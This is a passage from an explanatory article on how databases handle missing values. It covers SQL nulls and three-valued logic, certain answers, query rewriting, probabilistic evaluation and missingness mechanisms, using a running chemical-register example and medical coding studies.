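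Codd's language also let users retrieve the uncertain cases. A query normally returns the rows for which its condition is true, but with the qualifier MAYBE it instead returns the rows for which the condition has one of the two "missing" truth values. If D has an A-mark, the query for toxic compounds returns A, and the same query with MAYBE returns D. The chemist can therefore tell "unknown" from "false" by running both queries. Neither query returns C, because it has no row to hold a mark.

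Codd was arguing against a proposal by C. J. Date to store ordinary default values, such as "???" for an unknown city. A query for suppliers who are not in London would then return the suppliers with "???", because "???" differs from "London", even though some of them may well be in London. Codd also criticised a commercial database that used zero for every missing number, the same choice that later caused trouble in the Tox21 data. But he acknowledged that his own scheme had no way to record that a value was one of a few possibilities, or that one value was highly probable.

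Three truth values also have a mathematical defence. Console and colleagues considered what someone might know about a statement across all the possible worlds, the complete states of affairs that fit the data. They found six possible states of knowledge, including "true in some worlds and false in others" and "true in some worlds, perhaps in all". Using these as truth values gives a six-valued logic, but it breaks laws that databases use to rearrange queries and run them faster, such as "p AND p" equals p. Kleene's three-valued logic is the largest part of the six-valued logic that includes "true" and keeps those laws.

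Date objects that a result can be correct by Kleene's tables and still be wrong in the real world. *What's Wrong with Nulls?*, a section of Date's textbook *SQL and Relational Theory*, gives the example of a database with one supplier, in London, and one part, whose city is null. A query for pairs of supplier and part where the two cities differ or the part's city is not Paris returns nothing in SQL, because both comparisons involve the null and the condition becomes "unknown OR unknown". But the pair belongs in the answer whatever the missing city is, because if the part is in Paris, its city differs from London, and if it isn't in Paris, the other half of the condition is true.

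Date concludes that one can never trust the answers from a database with nulls. That is too strong, since many query conditions never involve a null, but Date is right that the output carries no warning. In this example, SQL misses a correct answer. With NOT EXISTS, the compounds it returned as having no toxic result included one whose result was unknown. Database theorists distinguish these two kinds of error using certain answers, which are answers that are correct in every possible world.

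### SQL with two truth values

Libkin and Peterfreund propose keeping nulls but dropping the truth value "unknown". In their simplest version, any comparison with a null is false, and AND, OR and NOT then work as in ordinary logic. A variant treats two nulls as equal, as SQL's set operations already do.

They proved that neither version loses any expressive power. For every query under the present rules, there is a query under the new rules that returns the same answer on every database, and the reverse also holds. The translated query is longer by at most a constant factor. For example, the NOT IN query on R and S returns both 1 and the null under the simplest version. To get that result from today's SQL, one has to keep the nulls in R explicitly and remove the nulls from S:

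`SELECT A FROM R WHERE A IS NULL OR A NOT IN (SELECT A FROM S WHERE A IS NOT NULL)`

To see how many existing queries would be affected by a switch to two-valued logic, Libkin and Peterfreund examined the 121 queries in two standard benchmarks that vendors use to measure database speed. Of these, 120 give the same results under two-valued and three-valued logic. In those 120, the columns that appear under a negation cannot contain nulls. Libkin and Peterfreund attribute this to experienced authors who know how to avoid the traps, so the figure is weak evidence about queries written in a hurry over data with many gaps.

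They also asked a group of users ten questions and received 57 responses, 81% of them from practitioners. Where two-valued and three-valued logic gave different answers, respondents preferred the two-valued one by about three to one on average. On a question about a foreign key, a constraint that requires a value to appear in another table, respondents split almost evenly between two-valued logic, three-valued logic and "don't know".

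The proof shows that programmers could still write every query they can write now, but it doesn't show that the same query would be as safe. In two-valued SQL, result = 'toxic' would be false for D, whose result is null, so NOT (result = 'toxic') would be true. A query for compounds that are not toxic would then return B and D, whereas today it returns only B. The chemist would have to remember to add "result IS NOT NULL" to exclude D. Two-valued SQL would still confuse unknown with false, though more predictably, because it would do so at each comparison rather than after evaluating the whole condition.

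### Tables without nulls

The more radical proposal is to have no nulls in the query language. Aref and colleagues, who all work at RelationalAI, argue for this from their experience with the company's language, Rel. They split a table until no row has an empty cell. The Test table would become three tables. One lists the row numbers 1, 2 and 3, another links them to the compounds A, B and D, and the third links row 1 to "toxic" and row 2 to "non-toxic". Row 3 has no entry in the third table because D has no result.

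The usual complaint is that users must then keep joining the pieces together, which is slow and tedious. Aref and colleagues reply that the system can store the data in any form, even as one table with nulls, as long as users never see the nulls. Wang likewise proposes that users write queries as if for the original table and that the system translate them into standard SQL.

After the split, NOT IN, NOT EXISTS and EXCEPT agree. R's only recorded value is 1 and S has none, so all three queries return 1. But if the missing value in S is also 1, that answer is wrong. In the register, D's blank cell has become a missing row like C's, and SQL treats missing rows as false. Removing the toxic compounds from the full list still leaves B, C and D.

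A user can still find D with a test Wang adds, called MISSING, which checks whether a row number is absent from the table of results. The closed-world assumption is correct here, because the database has a complete list of its own entries. Wang also keeps the row number of a row whose cells are all empty. Five such rows might show that a survey had lost the answers of five people, and deleting them would hide the loss. Both measures work only if someone has created a row, so they work for D but not for C.

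Darwen's design goes further by turning each reason for a gap into a positive statement with its own table. In his example, one table lists people and their salaries, another lists people whose salary is unknown, and a third lists people who have no salary. A constraint requires everyone to appear in exactly one of the three. The register could have separate tables for toxic, non-toxic, pending and untested compounds, with the same constraint. D would go in the pending table and C in the untested table. The database would reject a new compound if a clerk didn't put it in any of the four. A chemist looking for compounds that passed the test could query the non-toxic table and get only B, as with strong negation.

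Only this proposal deals with both C and D, and it takes the most work. Darwen says that SQL can express the constraint only in "awful" longhand, if at all. Adding a compound means changing two tables in a single step, because either change alone would break the rules. People can still query the wrong table, and a search for compounds that are not in the toxic table still returns B, C and D. Darwen also shows how to reassemble the pieces into one readable table, with phrases such as "Salary unknown" in the cells. If the company does this for the register, D's result becomes the ordinary text "result pending", and a query for results other than "toxic" returns D along with B, just as the query about London returned the suppliers with "???".

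## Certain answers and the errors SQL makes without them

To call SQL's treatment of D an error, we need a standard of correctness that doesn't come from SQL's own rules. Since the late 1970s, database theorists have used certain answers as that standard. An answer is certain if it holds whatever the missing data turn out to be.

### Possible worlds

Write ⊥ for a null. A valuation v gives every null in a database D a value, and v(D) is the complete database that results. A complete database that D could stand for is a possible world. The closed and open readings of missing data give different sets of worlds:

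- Closed reading: { v(D) : v is a valuation }
- Open reading: { W : W is complete, and v(D) ⊆ W for some valuation v }

Under the closed reading, we have all the rows but don't know what belongs in the blank cells. The open reading also allows for missing rows.

If Q is a query and Q(W) is its result in world W, then:

- certain answers = ⋂ Q(W), the rows that are in the result in every possible world
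- possible answers = ⋃ Q(W), the rows that are in the result in at least one

The register has one null, D's test result. The theory usually lets a null stand for any value at all, but here the value must be "toxic" or "non-toxic", so the closed reading gives two worlds. The chemist's query for compounds with no toxic result comes out as follows:

| D's result | Compounds with no toxic result |
|---|---|
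| toxic | B, C |
| non-toxic | B, C, D |

The certain answers are B and C, and the possible answers are B, C and D. SQL returns all three, so D is a false positive, a returned answer that is not certain. The name is a little misleading because D may turn out to be non-toxic; the error is that SQL returned it without grounds. A false negative is a certain answer that the system leaves out, such as D in the query for compounds that are toxic or not toxic.

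C counts as a certain answer even though nobody has tested it. Under the closed reading, the nulls can take different values but the set of rows is fixed, so D's blank counts as an unknown value, while C's missing row means that no such row exists. This limitation applies to everything below that relies on the closed reading.

The formula for certain answers also has to be changed to handle rows that contain nulls. If the chemist asks for the whole Test table, D's row is (D, toxic) in one world and (D, non-toxic) in the other. Neither row appears in both worlds, so the intersection omits D. In *SQL’s Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, Libkin (2016) revives Lipski's 1984 definition, under which a row t is certain if v(t) ∈ Q(v(D)) for every valuation v, where D is the database. The row (D, ⊥) is certain under this definition because v replaces the null with the same value in the table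 and in the answer.

### Plain nulls, repeated nulls and conditions

In 1984 Imieliński and Lipski described three kinds of table for incomplete data, which differ in the sets of worlds they can represent. In the simplest kind, every null is a separate unknown, as with D's blank.

In the second kind, nulls have labels, and the same label can occur in several cells. Suppose the company finds that D and another entry, E, are the same chemical under two names. The rows (D, ⊥₁) and (E, ⊥₁) record that both have the same unknown result. Plain nulls would also allow a world in which D is toxic and E is not.

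Neither kind can represent doubt about whether a row exists. Filling a null changes a row but never removes it, so a table with at least one row has at least one row in every world. Even a simple query can create this doubt. Suppose R contains only 1, S contains only ⊥, and a query returns the values in R that are not in S. The result is empty if ⊥ is 1, and otherwise it contains only 1. No table that relies on nulls alone has exactly those two worlds.

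The third kind, the conditional table, attaches a condition to each row, which exists only in the worlds where that condition is true. The result of the query on R and S is the row 1 with the condition ⊥ ≠ 1. Conditional tables can also record the test result for the mixture of C and D, which contradicted the closed-world assumption. One row lists C as toxic if x ≠ 1, and another lists D as toxic if x ≠ 2. If x is 1, only D is toxic. If x is 2, only C is, and for any other value both are, so at least one of them is toxic in every world.

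A system can carry these conditions through a whole query, as Liu, Libkin and Ternovska (2026), in *Almost Certain Query Answering over Incomplete Relational and Graph Data*, set out:

- Every row of a stored table starts with the condition "true".
- A filter adds its own test to the row's condition.
- A join of two rows combines their conditions with AND.
- If several rows become identical, for example because the query drops a column, one row remains and its condition joins theirs with OR.
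- In a set difference, each row of the first table gets an extra condition for every row of the second: that the second row does not exist or is not equal to it.

For the chemist's query on the original register, the filter keeps A with the condition "true" and D with the condition ⊥ = toxic. Removing these from the full list of compounds gives:

| compound | condition |
|---|---|
| B | true |
| C | true |
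| D | ⊥ ≠ toxic |

A row is a certain answer if its condition is true under every valuation, and a possible answer if it is true under at least one. The chemist can now see that D's place on the list depends on a missing result.

The company could represent the gap for C in the same way, with a row (C, toxic) that exists only if y = 1. But somebody would have to think of and enter such a row for every fact that might be missing, whereas the open reading covers them all at once.

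### Under the open reading, absence is never certain

If a fact f, such as Test(C, toxic), is not in the database D, "f is absent" is still not a certain answer. By definition, every possible world W is complete and contains v(D) for some valuation v. Adding f to W keeps it complete and still containing v(D), so the result is also a possible world. Since f is true in that world, "f is absent" does not hold in every possible world.

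The proof makes no assumptions about f or the database. Under the open reading, the query for compounds with no toxic result has no certain answers. Even B is not a certain answer, because some worlds contain both (B, non-toxic) and (B, toxic).

Rules about the data can exclude some of these worlds. If each compound can have only one result, B's non-toxic result rules out a toxic one, so B becomes a certain answer. C does not, because no recorded fact conflicts with (C, toxic). A certain "no" under the open reading therefore needs evidence incompatible with a "yes". Strong negation in a logic program has the same requirement.

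Libkin's 2016 paper includes an evaluation method for the open reading. Looking up a row gives true if the row is there and unknown if it isn't. SQL would have to treat C's missing row as unknown to be correct under the open reading. The method returns only certain answers but misses some of them, and no algorithm can find them all for every query in first-order logic, the part of SQL without totals and arithmetic. Partly for this reason, most of the research uses the closed reading.

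### Why negation causes the errors

Suppose the chemist asks which toxic compounds are in stock, and the system finds A in both the Test table and the stock list. Filling a null elsewhere or adding a row cannot undo that match, so A is an answer in every world, under either reading.

The same reasoning applies to every positive query, one without negation (including "is not equal to") or set difference. Guagliardo and Libkin (2017), in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, report that SQL returns only certain answers to such queries. A simpler method, naive evaluation, returns all the certain answers and no others. It treats each labelled null as an ordinary value, equal to itself and different from every other value.

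*Coping with Incomplete Data*, a survey by Console, Guagliardo and colleagues (2020), describes a larger class of safe queries under the closed reading, including queries such as "which students take all the courses?" That query is not safe under the open reading, because there may be a course that nobody has recorded.

This argument fails for queries with NOT. Such a query returns a row because it found no match, and filling in a null can create one, so the row may no longer belong in the answer. SQL also introduces a separate error, which Libkin attributes to the language's mixing of two logics. A subquery reduces unknown to false, as it did for D, and a NOT outside the subquery then turns that false into true.

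When a query contains two negations, SQL can return an answer that is wrong in almost every world. Console and colleagues' example is R − (S − T), where R and S both contain 1 and T contains a null. Let R be the storeroom, S the hazard list and T a list of withdrawn hazard warnings, and replace 1 with compound A. The chemist wants the compounds in the storeroom that are not on the hazard list, ignoring withdrawn warnings. The storeroom and the hazard list both contain A, and the only withdrawn warning is illegible.

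If the chemist writes this with NOT IN twice, the inner query compares A with the null, gets unknown and drops A, which leaves the hazard list empty. The outer query then returns A because A is not on the empty list. That is correct only if the illegible warning was for A; otherwise, A's warning is still in force.

### One missing order number

Guagliardo and Libkin show both kinds of error in a small database for a bookshop. It has three orders, Ord1, Ord2 and Ord3, and two customers, Cust1 and Cust2. The Payments table records who paid for what:

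| cust_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| Cust1 | Ord1 |
| Cust2 | Ord2 |

One query uses NOT IN to find orders missing from Payments, and correctly returns Ord3. Another uses NOT EXISTS to find customers with no payment that matches an order. It returns no customers, because both have paid for an order.

Now suppose that the "Ord2" in Payments becomes a null:

| Query | SQL before | SQL after | Certain answers after |
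|---|---|---|---|
| Orders without a payment | Ord3 | none | none |
| Customers without a paid order | none | Cust2 | none |
| Customers who paid for Ord2 or for an order other than Ord2 | Cust1, Cust2 | Cust1 | Cust1, Cust2 |

The first query no longer returns Ord3, which is correct by the standard of certain answers because the payment with the missing order number may have been for Ord3. The second query returns an answer that is not certain, because NOT EXISTS treats Cust2's unknown order number the same way it treated D's unknown result. The third query gives a false negative. It omits Cust2, who paid for some order, and every order either is or is not Ord2.

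The error about Cust2 is worse if Payments has a foreign key to Orders, as it would in most businesses. Cust2 has no paid order only if the missing number belongs to an order that is not in the Orders table. The foreign key rules this out, so Cust2 is not an answer in any possible world.

Finding certain answers to queries with negation is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. SQL's evaluation belongs to a class of very fast computations that provably cannot solve such problems, so its results must sometimes differ from the certain answers.

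### False positives in benchmark queries

To see whether this matters outside small examples, Guagliardo and Libkin ran queries with NOT EXISTS on TPC-H, a standard benchmark with artificial data about customers, orders, parts and suppliers. Some of the queries came from the benchmark and others were adapted from a textbook. Because the benchmark's data have no gaps, Guagliardo and Libkin blanked cells at random in the columns that can contain nulls. They varied the null rate, which is the chance of blanking a cell, from 0.5% to 10%.

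For each null rate, they generated 100 databases and ran every query five times with random parameters. The databases were about a thousandth of the usual size because checking for certain answers is slow. They wrote a program for each query that detects some of its false positives, so their counts are minimums.

Every query returned false positives, even when only 0.5% of the cells were null. In the extreme cases, nearly all the answers were false positives. The researchers picked queries with negation, so the results don't measure how often an average query goes wrong. But they show that a low null rate doesn't prevent false positives, because one null in a subquery can affect many rows of the result.

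### Rewriting a query to return only certain answers

SQL cannot avoid both kinds of error, but it can avoid one of them. Guagliardo and Libkin translate each query Q into two others. Q⁺ returns only certain answers, though perhaps not all of them. Q? covers everything that could be an answer, and perhaps more. The important rules are those for set difference:

- (Q₁ − Q₂)⁺ = the rows of Q₁⁺ that cannot match any row of Q₂?
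- (Q₁ − Q₂)? = Q₁? − Q₂⁺

Two rows can match if some way of filling their nulls makes them equal. For example, (⊥₁, 2) can match (3, ⊥₂) but not (3, 4). Ordinary set difference removes a row when the second table contains an equal row. The first rule also removes a row when the second table contains one that can match it.

In SQL, this mostly means adding tests for nulls inside NOT EXISTS. A condition A = B becomes:

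`A = B OR A IS NULL OR B IS NULL`

In the chemist's query, `result = 'toxic'` becomes `result = 'toxic' OR result IS NULL`. The subquery now finds D's row, so `NOT EXISTS` is false for D, and the query returns B and C. In the bookshop, the same change removes Cust2.

An earlier translation, from Libkin's 2016 paper, needed a list of the rows that are certainly not answers. To produce it, the system had to build every combination of the values in the database, and some queries ran out of memory on databases with fewer than 1,000 rows. The newer translation avoids this by using possible matches instead.

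Guagliardo and Libkin timed the rewritten queries on databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes with null rates of 1% to 5%. The results fell into three groups:

- For half of the queries, the rewritten version took at most 4% longer.
- Some rewritten queries ran more than a thousand times faster. Nearly all the original answers were false positives, so the rewritten version could establish early on that there was nothing to return, while the original spent its time collecting wrong answers.
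- Others ran at half the original speed on 1 gigabyte and a quarter on 10 gigabytes, mainly because database software plans queries with many ORs badly.

In the small databases, the rewritten queries returned every certain answer that the originals did, but that may not hold elsewhere. Console and colleagues' survey cites a later comparison in which the share of correct answers that the rewritten queries found fell quickly as the data became less complete. Failures are also easy to construct. For example, the rewritten query for compounds that are toxic or not toxic still omits D, because it tests each half of the condition separately and neither half is certain.

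Libkin prefers false negatives to false positives, arguing that hiding part of the truth is better than telling an outright lie. That preference is right for a list of compounds that are safe to handle. For a list of compounds that require gloves, leaving out a toxic one is the dangerous error, so Q? is the useful query. It returns A and D when applied to "which compounds have a toxic result?" Neither version adds C, because both use the closed reading.

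### When certain answers are too cautious

When the list of toxic samples contained A and one sample that had lost its label, NOT IN returned nothing. The set of certain answers is also empty, and would be even if the company had 10,000 compounds, because any compound except A might be the unlabelled sample. The empty result contains no errors, but the chemist cannot use it because it leaves out at least 9,998 compounds that are not on the list.

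A system could at least separate possible answers from impossible ones. Console, Guagliardo and Libkin (2016), in *Approximations and Refinements of Certain Answers via Many-Valued Logics*, label each candidate answer as certainly true, certainly false or unknown. For the chemist, A is certainly not an answer and the other 9,999 compounds are unknown. This is more informative than an empty list, but a compound with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the lost sample gets the same label as one with an even chance.

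Another approach ranks the uncertain answers. Libkin (2018), in *Certain Answers meet Zero-One Laws*, calls one answer better than another if it is true in all the same worlds and some others. In his example, a shop wants to know which products its customers buy only from one supplier, and some of the product names are missing. One candidate is wrong only if two unknown products are the same. A second is wrong in that case and also if an unknown customer turns out to be a particular person, so the first is better. This ranking doesn't require estimating probabilities, but it doesn't help with the 9,999 compounds because each is wrong in a different world.

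### Treating nulls as new values

Libkin's 2018 paper also measures how close an answer is to being certain. Suppose each null can take any of k values, with every valuation equally likely. For a candidate answer t, let μₖ be the share of valuations under which t is correct:

μₖ = (valuations v with v(t) ∈ Q(v(D))) / (all valuations into the k values)

In the bookshop, Ord2 has no payment unless the missing number is Ord2, so μₖ = (k − 1)/k. This is 99% with 100 possible values and approaches 1 as k grows.

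Libkin proved that for almost any query in a standard query language, the limit is either 0 or 1, and that it is 1 exactly when naive evaluation returns the answer. Certain answers are hard to compute, but answers that are almost certainly true in this sense are as easy to compute as the answers to an ordinary query.

The reason is that accidental matches are rare when the number of nulls is fixed and the range of values is huge. A random valuation then almost always gives each null a value that occurs nowhere else in the database or the query. Naive evaluation treats each null as such a value. Query languages treat all values not mentioned in the query the same way, so all these valuations give the same answer, apart from the names of the new values.

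The bookshop example shows how much the result depends on "a huge range of values". Naive evaluation treats the missing order number as something other than Ord1, Ord2 or Ord3, so it returns Ord2 and Ord3 as unpaid, although Cust2 had paid for Ord2. If the missing number must be one of the three orders, each equally likely, then k is 3 and the probability that Ord2 is unpaid is only 2/3.

The result is worse if no order can be paid for twice. The missing number is then Ord2 or Ord3, so exactly one of them is unpaid. Each has a probability of 1/2 of being unpaid, and the list "Ord2, Ord3" is wrong in every possible world. Similarly, naive evaluation returns all of the company's 10,000 compounds except A, and each answer is very likely to be correct, but the list is sure to include a toxic compound unless the unlabelled sample is A.

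Libkin uses conditional probability for such rules and counts only the valuations that satisfy them. The limit still exists, but it can be any fraction from 0 to 1 and is generally hard to compute. D's null can take only two values, "toxic" and "non-toxic", and that range won't grow. Naive evaluation treats the null as different from "toxic", so it returns D as a compound with no toxic result, just as SQL does with NOT EXISTS.

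### How large the range has to be

Real values are rarely equally likely. Liu and colleagues extended the result to unequal probabilities, provided that the nulls are independent and the probability of the most common value shrinks towards zero as the range grows. This excludes some skewed data. In a Zipf distribution, for example, the probability of the nth most common value is proportional to 1/nˢ. The result holds if s is at most 1, but if s is 2, the probability of the most common value never falls below about 61%.

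The main example is a clinical trial that needs people without a certain genetic disorder. One patient's diagnosis is pending, so the diagnosis code is null, and naive evaluation includes the patient. There are more than 12,000 diagnosis codes, so if none is especially likely, the risk that the patient has the disorder is tiny. The risk is much higher if the pending test is for that disorder, because the reason a value is missing can tell us something about the value.

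Liu and colleagues also measured how often naive evaluation returns false positives, meaning answers that are not certain. They used small databases with 1% to 5% nulls, built the condition for each answer, and used a logic solver to check whether it was true under every valuation. They tested four SQL queries adapted from Guagliardo and Libkin's experiments. One had no false positives, and in two others between 0.4% and 4.9% of answers were false positives. For the fourth, all 165 answers were false positives at every null rate. For a query on graph data, the share of false positives rose from 36% to 68%.

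Liu and colleagues then estimated the probability that each of a sample of these uncertain answers was correct. In typical cases, it passed 80% once there were about 20 times as many possible values as nulls that affected the answer. They call this highly reliable, though at that threshold one answer in five is still wrong. The query with 165 false positives had about 345 relevant nulls per answer. It needed about 1,550 possible values to reach 80% when all values were equally likely, and about 600,000 under a skewed distribution arranged as unfavourably as possible.

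All of this concerns missing values. Libkin showed that the link between naive evaluation and probability does not hold for missing rows. Suppose a table of toxic compounds is empty and a user asks whether no compound is toxic. Naive evaluation returns "yes". Under the open reading, any of k compounds might belong in the table, which gives 2ᵏ possible tables, only one of them empty. If all are equally likely, the probability that "yes" is correct is 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten compounds and approaches 0 as k grows. Equal likelihood is a crude assumption, since it gives every compound an even chance of being toxic, but the probability still approaches 0 if each compound independently has any fixed chance above zero of being toxic.

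## When a missing value is itself evidence

The closed-world assumption treats a missing fact as false, while the theory of certain answers lets a missing value be anything. Neither uses what people know about how data go missing. Suppose the chemist finds no toxic result for compound C. C is probably harmless if the laboratory has tested nearly everything and enters every toxic result, but the chemist has learned very little if it has tested only one compound in ten.

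### The probability that an unrecorded fact is true

Let p be the probability that a compound is toxic before anyone looks in the register. Let r be the register's recall, which here is the share of toxic compounds that have a toxic result in it. Assume that the register never lists a harmless compound as toxic. A compound without a toxic result is then one of two things:

- toxic, but missed by the register, with probability p(1 − r)
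- not toxic, with probability 1 − p

Dividing the probability of the toxic case by the total gives:

P(toxic | no toxic result) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 compounds are toxic, so p is 0.2. With a recall of 0.5, the register lists 100 of the 200. The other 900 compounds have no toxic result, but 100 of them (11%) are toxic.

| Recall | Compounds with no toxic result | Toxic ones among them | Probability of being toxic |
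|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 820 | 20 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The closed-world assumption is the case where recall is 1. When recall is 0, an absent record does not change the probability. The open-world assumption gives "unknown" in all four rows because it does not use r.

An absent record multiplies the odds that a compound is toxic by 1 − r, where r is the register's recall. With a recall of 0.9, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 40. If a second register with the same recall also has no toxic result, and its gaps are independent of the first register's, the odds fall to 1 to 400.

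A risk of 2.4% may be acceptable for one compound, but a query can return many. If the chemist takes 50 compounds with that risk, and the risks are independent, there is about a 71% chance that at least one is toxic. The register would need a recall of about 96% to bring the risk for each compound below 1%.

### A missing diagnosis code

Hospitals record diagnoses as standard codes, mainly for billing, and researchers count the codes to find out how common a disease is. They treat anyone without the code as not having the disease. Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, tested this practice for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Trained physicians read the charts of 10,334 cases from ten German hospitals and compared their diagnoses with the codes.

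Severe sepsis occurred in 3.3% of admissions according to the charts, but in only 1.4% according to the codes. The recall of the codes, which medical researchers call sensitivity, was 34.4%. With p = 0.033 and r = 0.344, the formula predicts that 2.2% of the patients without a code had severe sepsis, which matches the share the physicians found. The formula assumes that there are no false records, which is nearly true here because 99.8% of the patients without severe sepsis had no code for it.

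Reading a missing code as "no severe sepsis" was therefore right for 97.8% of those patients, mostly because severe sepsis is rare. Answering "no" for every patient without looking at the codes would have been right 96.7% of the time, so the missing code adds little.

Recall also differed between hospitals, from 10.7% to 58.5%. If 3.3% of patients had severe sepsis at both the hospital with the lowest recall and the one with the highest, a patient without a code would still have a 3.0% chance of having it at the first and a 1.4% chance at the second. Schwarzkopf and colleagues also calculated each hospital's death rate from sepsis, adjusted for how ill its patients were. The rates based on codes had almost no correlation with the rates based on charts (0.09), so one could not use the codes to tell which hospitals treated sepsis well.

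Sepsis is a bad case, but diagnosis codes can miss many patients with other conditions too. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies of diagnosis codes, and the middle half of the recall figures ran from 44% to 91%. Recall can also vary between conditions within one set of records. Australian statistics on general practice usually count only coded diagnoses, although doctors can type a diagnosis as ordinary text. *Undercounting diagnoses in Australian general practice* (Canaway, Chidgey and colleagues, 2024) used data from 84 practices and found that counting codes alone missed 2.6% of the patients with type 2 diabetes and 36.7% of those with asthma. The paper suggests that fewer diabetes patients were missed because a government scheme had paid practices to improve their diabetes records.

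*First-time diagnosis and referral practices for individuals with CKD* reports that 98.4% of people in Japanese clinics who met the criteria for chronic kidney disease had no code for it 90 days later, so a missing code in those records is almost no evidence of healthy kidneys.

### Three missingness mechanisms

The formula uses a single recall for all toxic compounds, which assumes that each is equally likely to be registered. The sepsis codes, however, missed milder cases more often. In a later analysis of the same charts, *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025) found septic shock, the most dangerous form, in 69.6% of the coded cases but only 40.9% of the uncoded ones. Missing the milder cases made sepsis look both rarer and deadlier than it was. Of the coded patients, 41.9% died, compared with 27.8% of all patients with severe sepsis.

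Statisticians call the process that decides which values go missing the missingness mechanism. They distinguish three kinds, in a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Each could explain a blank in the compound register:

- **Missing completely at random.** A faulty printer loses one result in ten, whatever the result and whichever the compound. A blank is no evidence about toxicity, and the surviving results are a fair sample.
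- **Missing at random.** The chance of losing a result depends only on something the register does contain, such as which laboratory ran the test.
- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on the missing result itself, even after allowing for everything else in the register. For example, staff may withhold results because they are toxic.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because such a gap can still be evidence. Suppose the company uses two laboratories. North tests pesticides and is careless with its paperwork, while South tests food additives and is tidy:

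| Laboratory | Compounds tested | Toxic | Results lost | Toxic among the lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| South | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Of the 140 surviving results, 29 are toxic, or 21%. Applying that rate to the 60 blanks would give an estimate of about 12 toxic compounds, but there are 21. The company can remove the error by estimating each laboratory separately, because the toxic rate among each laboratory's blanks is the same as among its surviving results, 40% for North and 10% for South.

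### When toxic results go missing more often

No such adjustment is available if the result itself affects whether it reaches the register. Let r be the chance that the register contains the result of a toxic compound, and s the chance that it contains the result of a harmless one. For a compound with no result at all:

P(toxic | no result) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − s))

The earlier formula is the case s = 0, a register that lists only toxic results. With p = 0.2 again, the probability depends heavily on the difference between r and s:

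| Toxic results recorded (r) | Harmless results recorded (s) | Probability that a compound with no result is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If the register contains half of the toxic results and 90% of the harmless ones, a compound with no result is more likely to be toxic than not. The closed-world answer about C would then be wrong more often than right.

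The chemist's original query would hide this. Out of 1,000 compounds, 100 have a toxic result, 720 have a harmless one and 180 have none. The query for compounds with no toxic result returns 900 compounds, of which 100, or 11%, are toxic, the same share as before. But the risk is zero for the 720 compounds that passed, like B, and 56% for the 180 without a result, like C and D.

Companies do withhold toxicity results, and European officials cannot tell a withheld study from one that nobody ran. European law requires pesticide makers to submit every toxicity study they have performed. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) covers 35 studies of harm to the developing brain that companies had given to the US regulator. The companies had not disclosed nine of them to the European authorities, and seven of the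 nine had an actual or potential effect on regulation. The search followed an earlier case, described in *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022). A company-sponsored study in 2001 of one form of the weedkiller glyphosate showed an effect on the movement of young rats, but the European authorities never received it.

### From a missingness graph to weighted worlds

In *Database Querying under Missing Values Governed by Missingness Mechanisms*, Bertossi, Toumani and Buron (2026) propose a way for a database to use the missingness mechanism when it answers a query. Their method uses missingness graphs, which Karthika Mohan and Judea Pearl developed.

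In such a graph, each column that can have gaps gets three nodes: the true value, a switch that is on when the value is missing, and the entry that users see. The entry equals the true value unless the switch is on, which makes it blank. Arrows into the switch show what affects it. The faulty printer example has no such arrows. In the example of the two laboratories, an arrow runs from the laboratory to the switch. When results are withheld, the arrow runs from the true value to the switch. Bertossi and colleagues call this self-censorship and give the example of people who don't report their salary because it is very high.

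The method then has four steps:

1. Attach probabilities to the graph, such as how common each value is and how often the switch is on.
2. Replace each incomplete row with a block of completed rows, one for each possible value. The weight of each is its probability given the rest of the row and the fact that the value is missing.
3. Pick one row from every block to make a possible world, and multiply the weights to get its probability.
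4. Run the query in each world, and add up the probabilities of the worlds that give the same answer.

D's row becomes a block of two rows. If toxic results reach the register half the time and harmless ones 90% of the time, (D, toxic) has a weight of 0.56 and (D, non-toxic) has 0.44. If the printer caused the gap, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The query for compounds with no toxic result now returns D with a probability of 0.44 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, whereas SQL returned it without any warning.

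The worked example in Bertossi and colleagues has eight rows with a column of numbers that can be 0, 1 or 2. Five of the numbers are known (0, 0, 0, 1 and 2) and three are missing. The switch depends only on another column, which is complete and unrelated to the number, so a gap is no evidence about the value. Each missing number is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. Three blocks of three rows make 27 worlds, and a query for the total of the column has seven possible answers:

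| Total | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 12.5% | 18.8% | 28.1% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

SQL would skip the nulls and return 3, which is correct only if all three missing numbers are 0. Filling every gap with its most likely value also gives 3. That is the most probable single combination of values, but the most probable total is 5, because more combinations add up to it.

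### Choosing the worlds that fit best

Adding up all the worlds soon becomes impractical, since their number grows exponentially with the number of missing values. Bertossi and colleagues prove that the task is #P-hard even for queries that only filter, join and drop columns, so no known method is fast in every case.

They therefore propose to query only the worlds that best match the graph's probabilities. Worlds that contain the same rows, apart from the row labels, form a class. For each class, one compares the share W(t) of each kind of row t with the share M(t) that the graph predicts. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

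distance = Σ W(t) · ln(W(t) / M(t))

The classes with the smallest distance are the most compliant, and the system returns the answer from each of them together with the probability of the class. In the example, two classes have a distance of 0.431. Their missing numbers are 0, 0 and 1, which gives a total of 4, or 0, 0 and 2, which gives 5. (Bertossi and colleagues also include the world with three zeros, but its distance works out at 0.452.)

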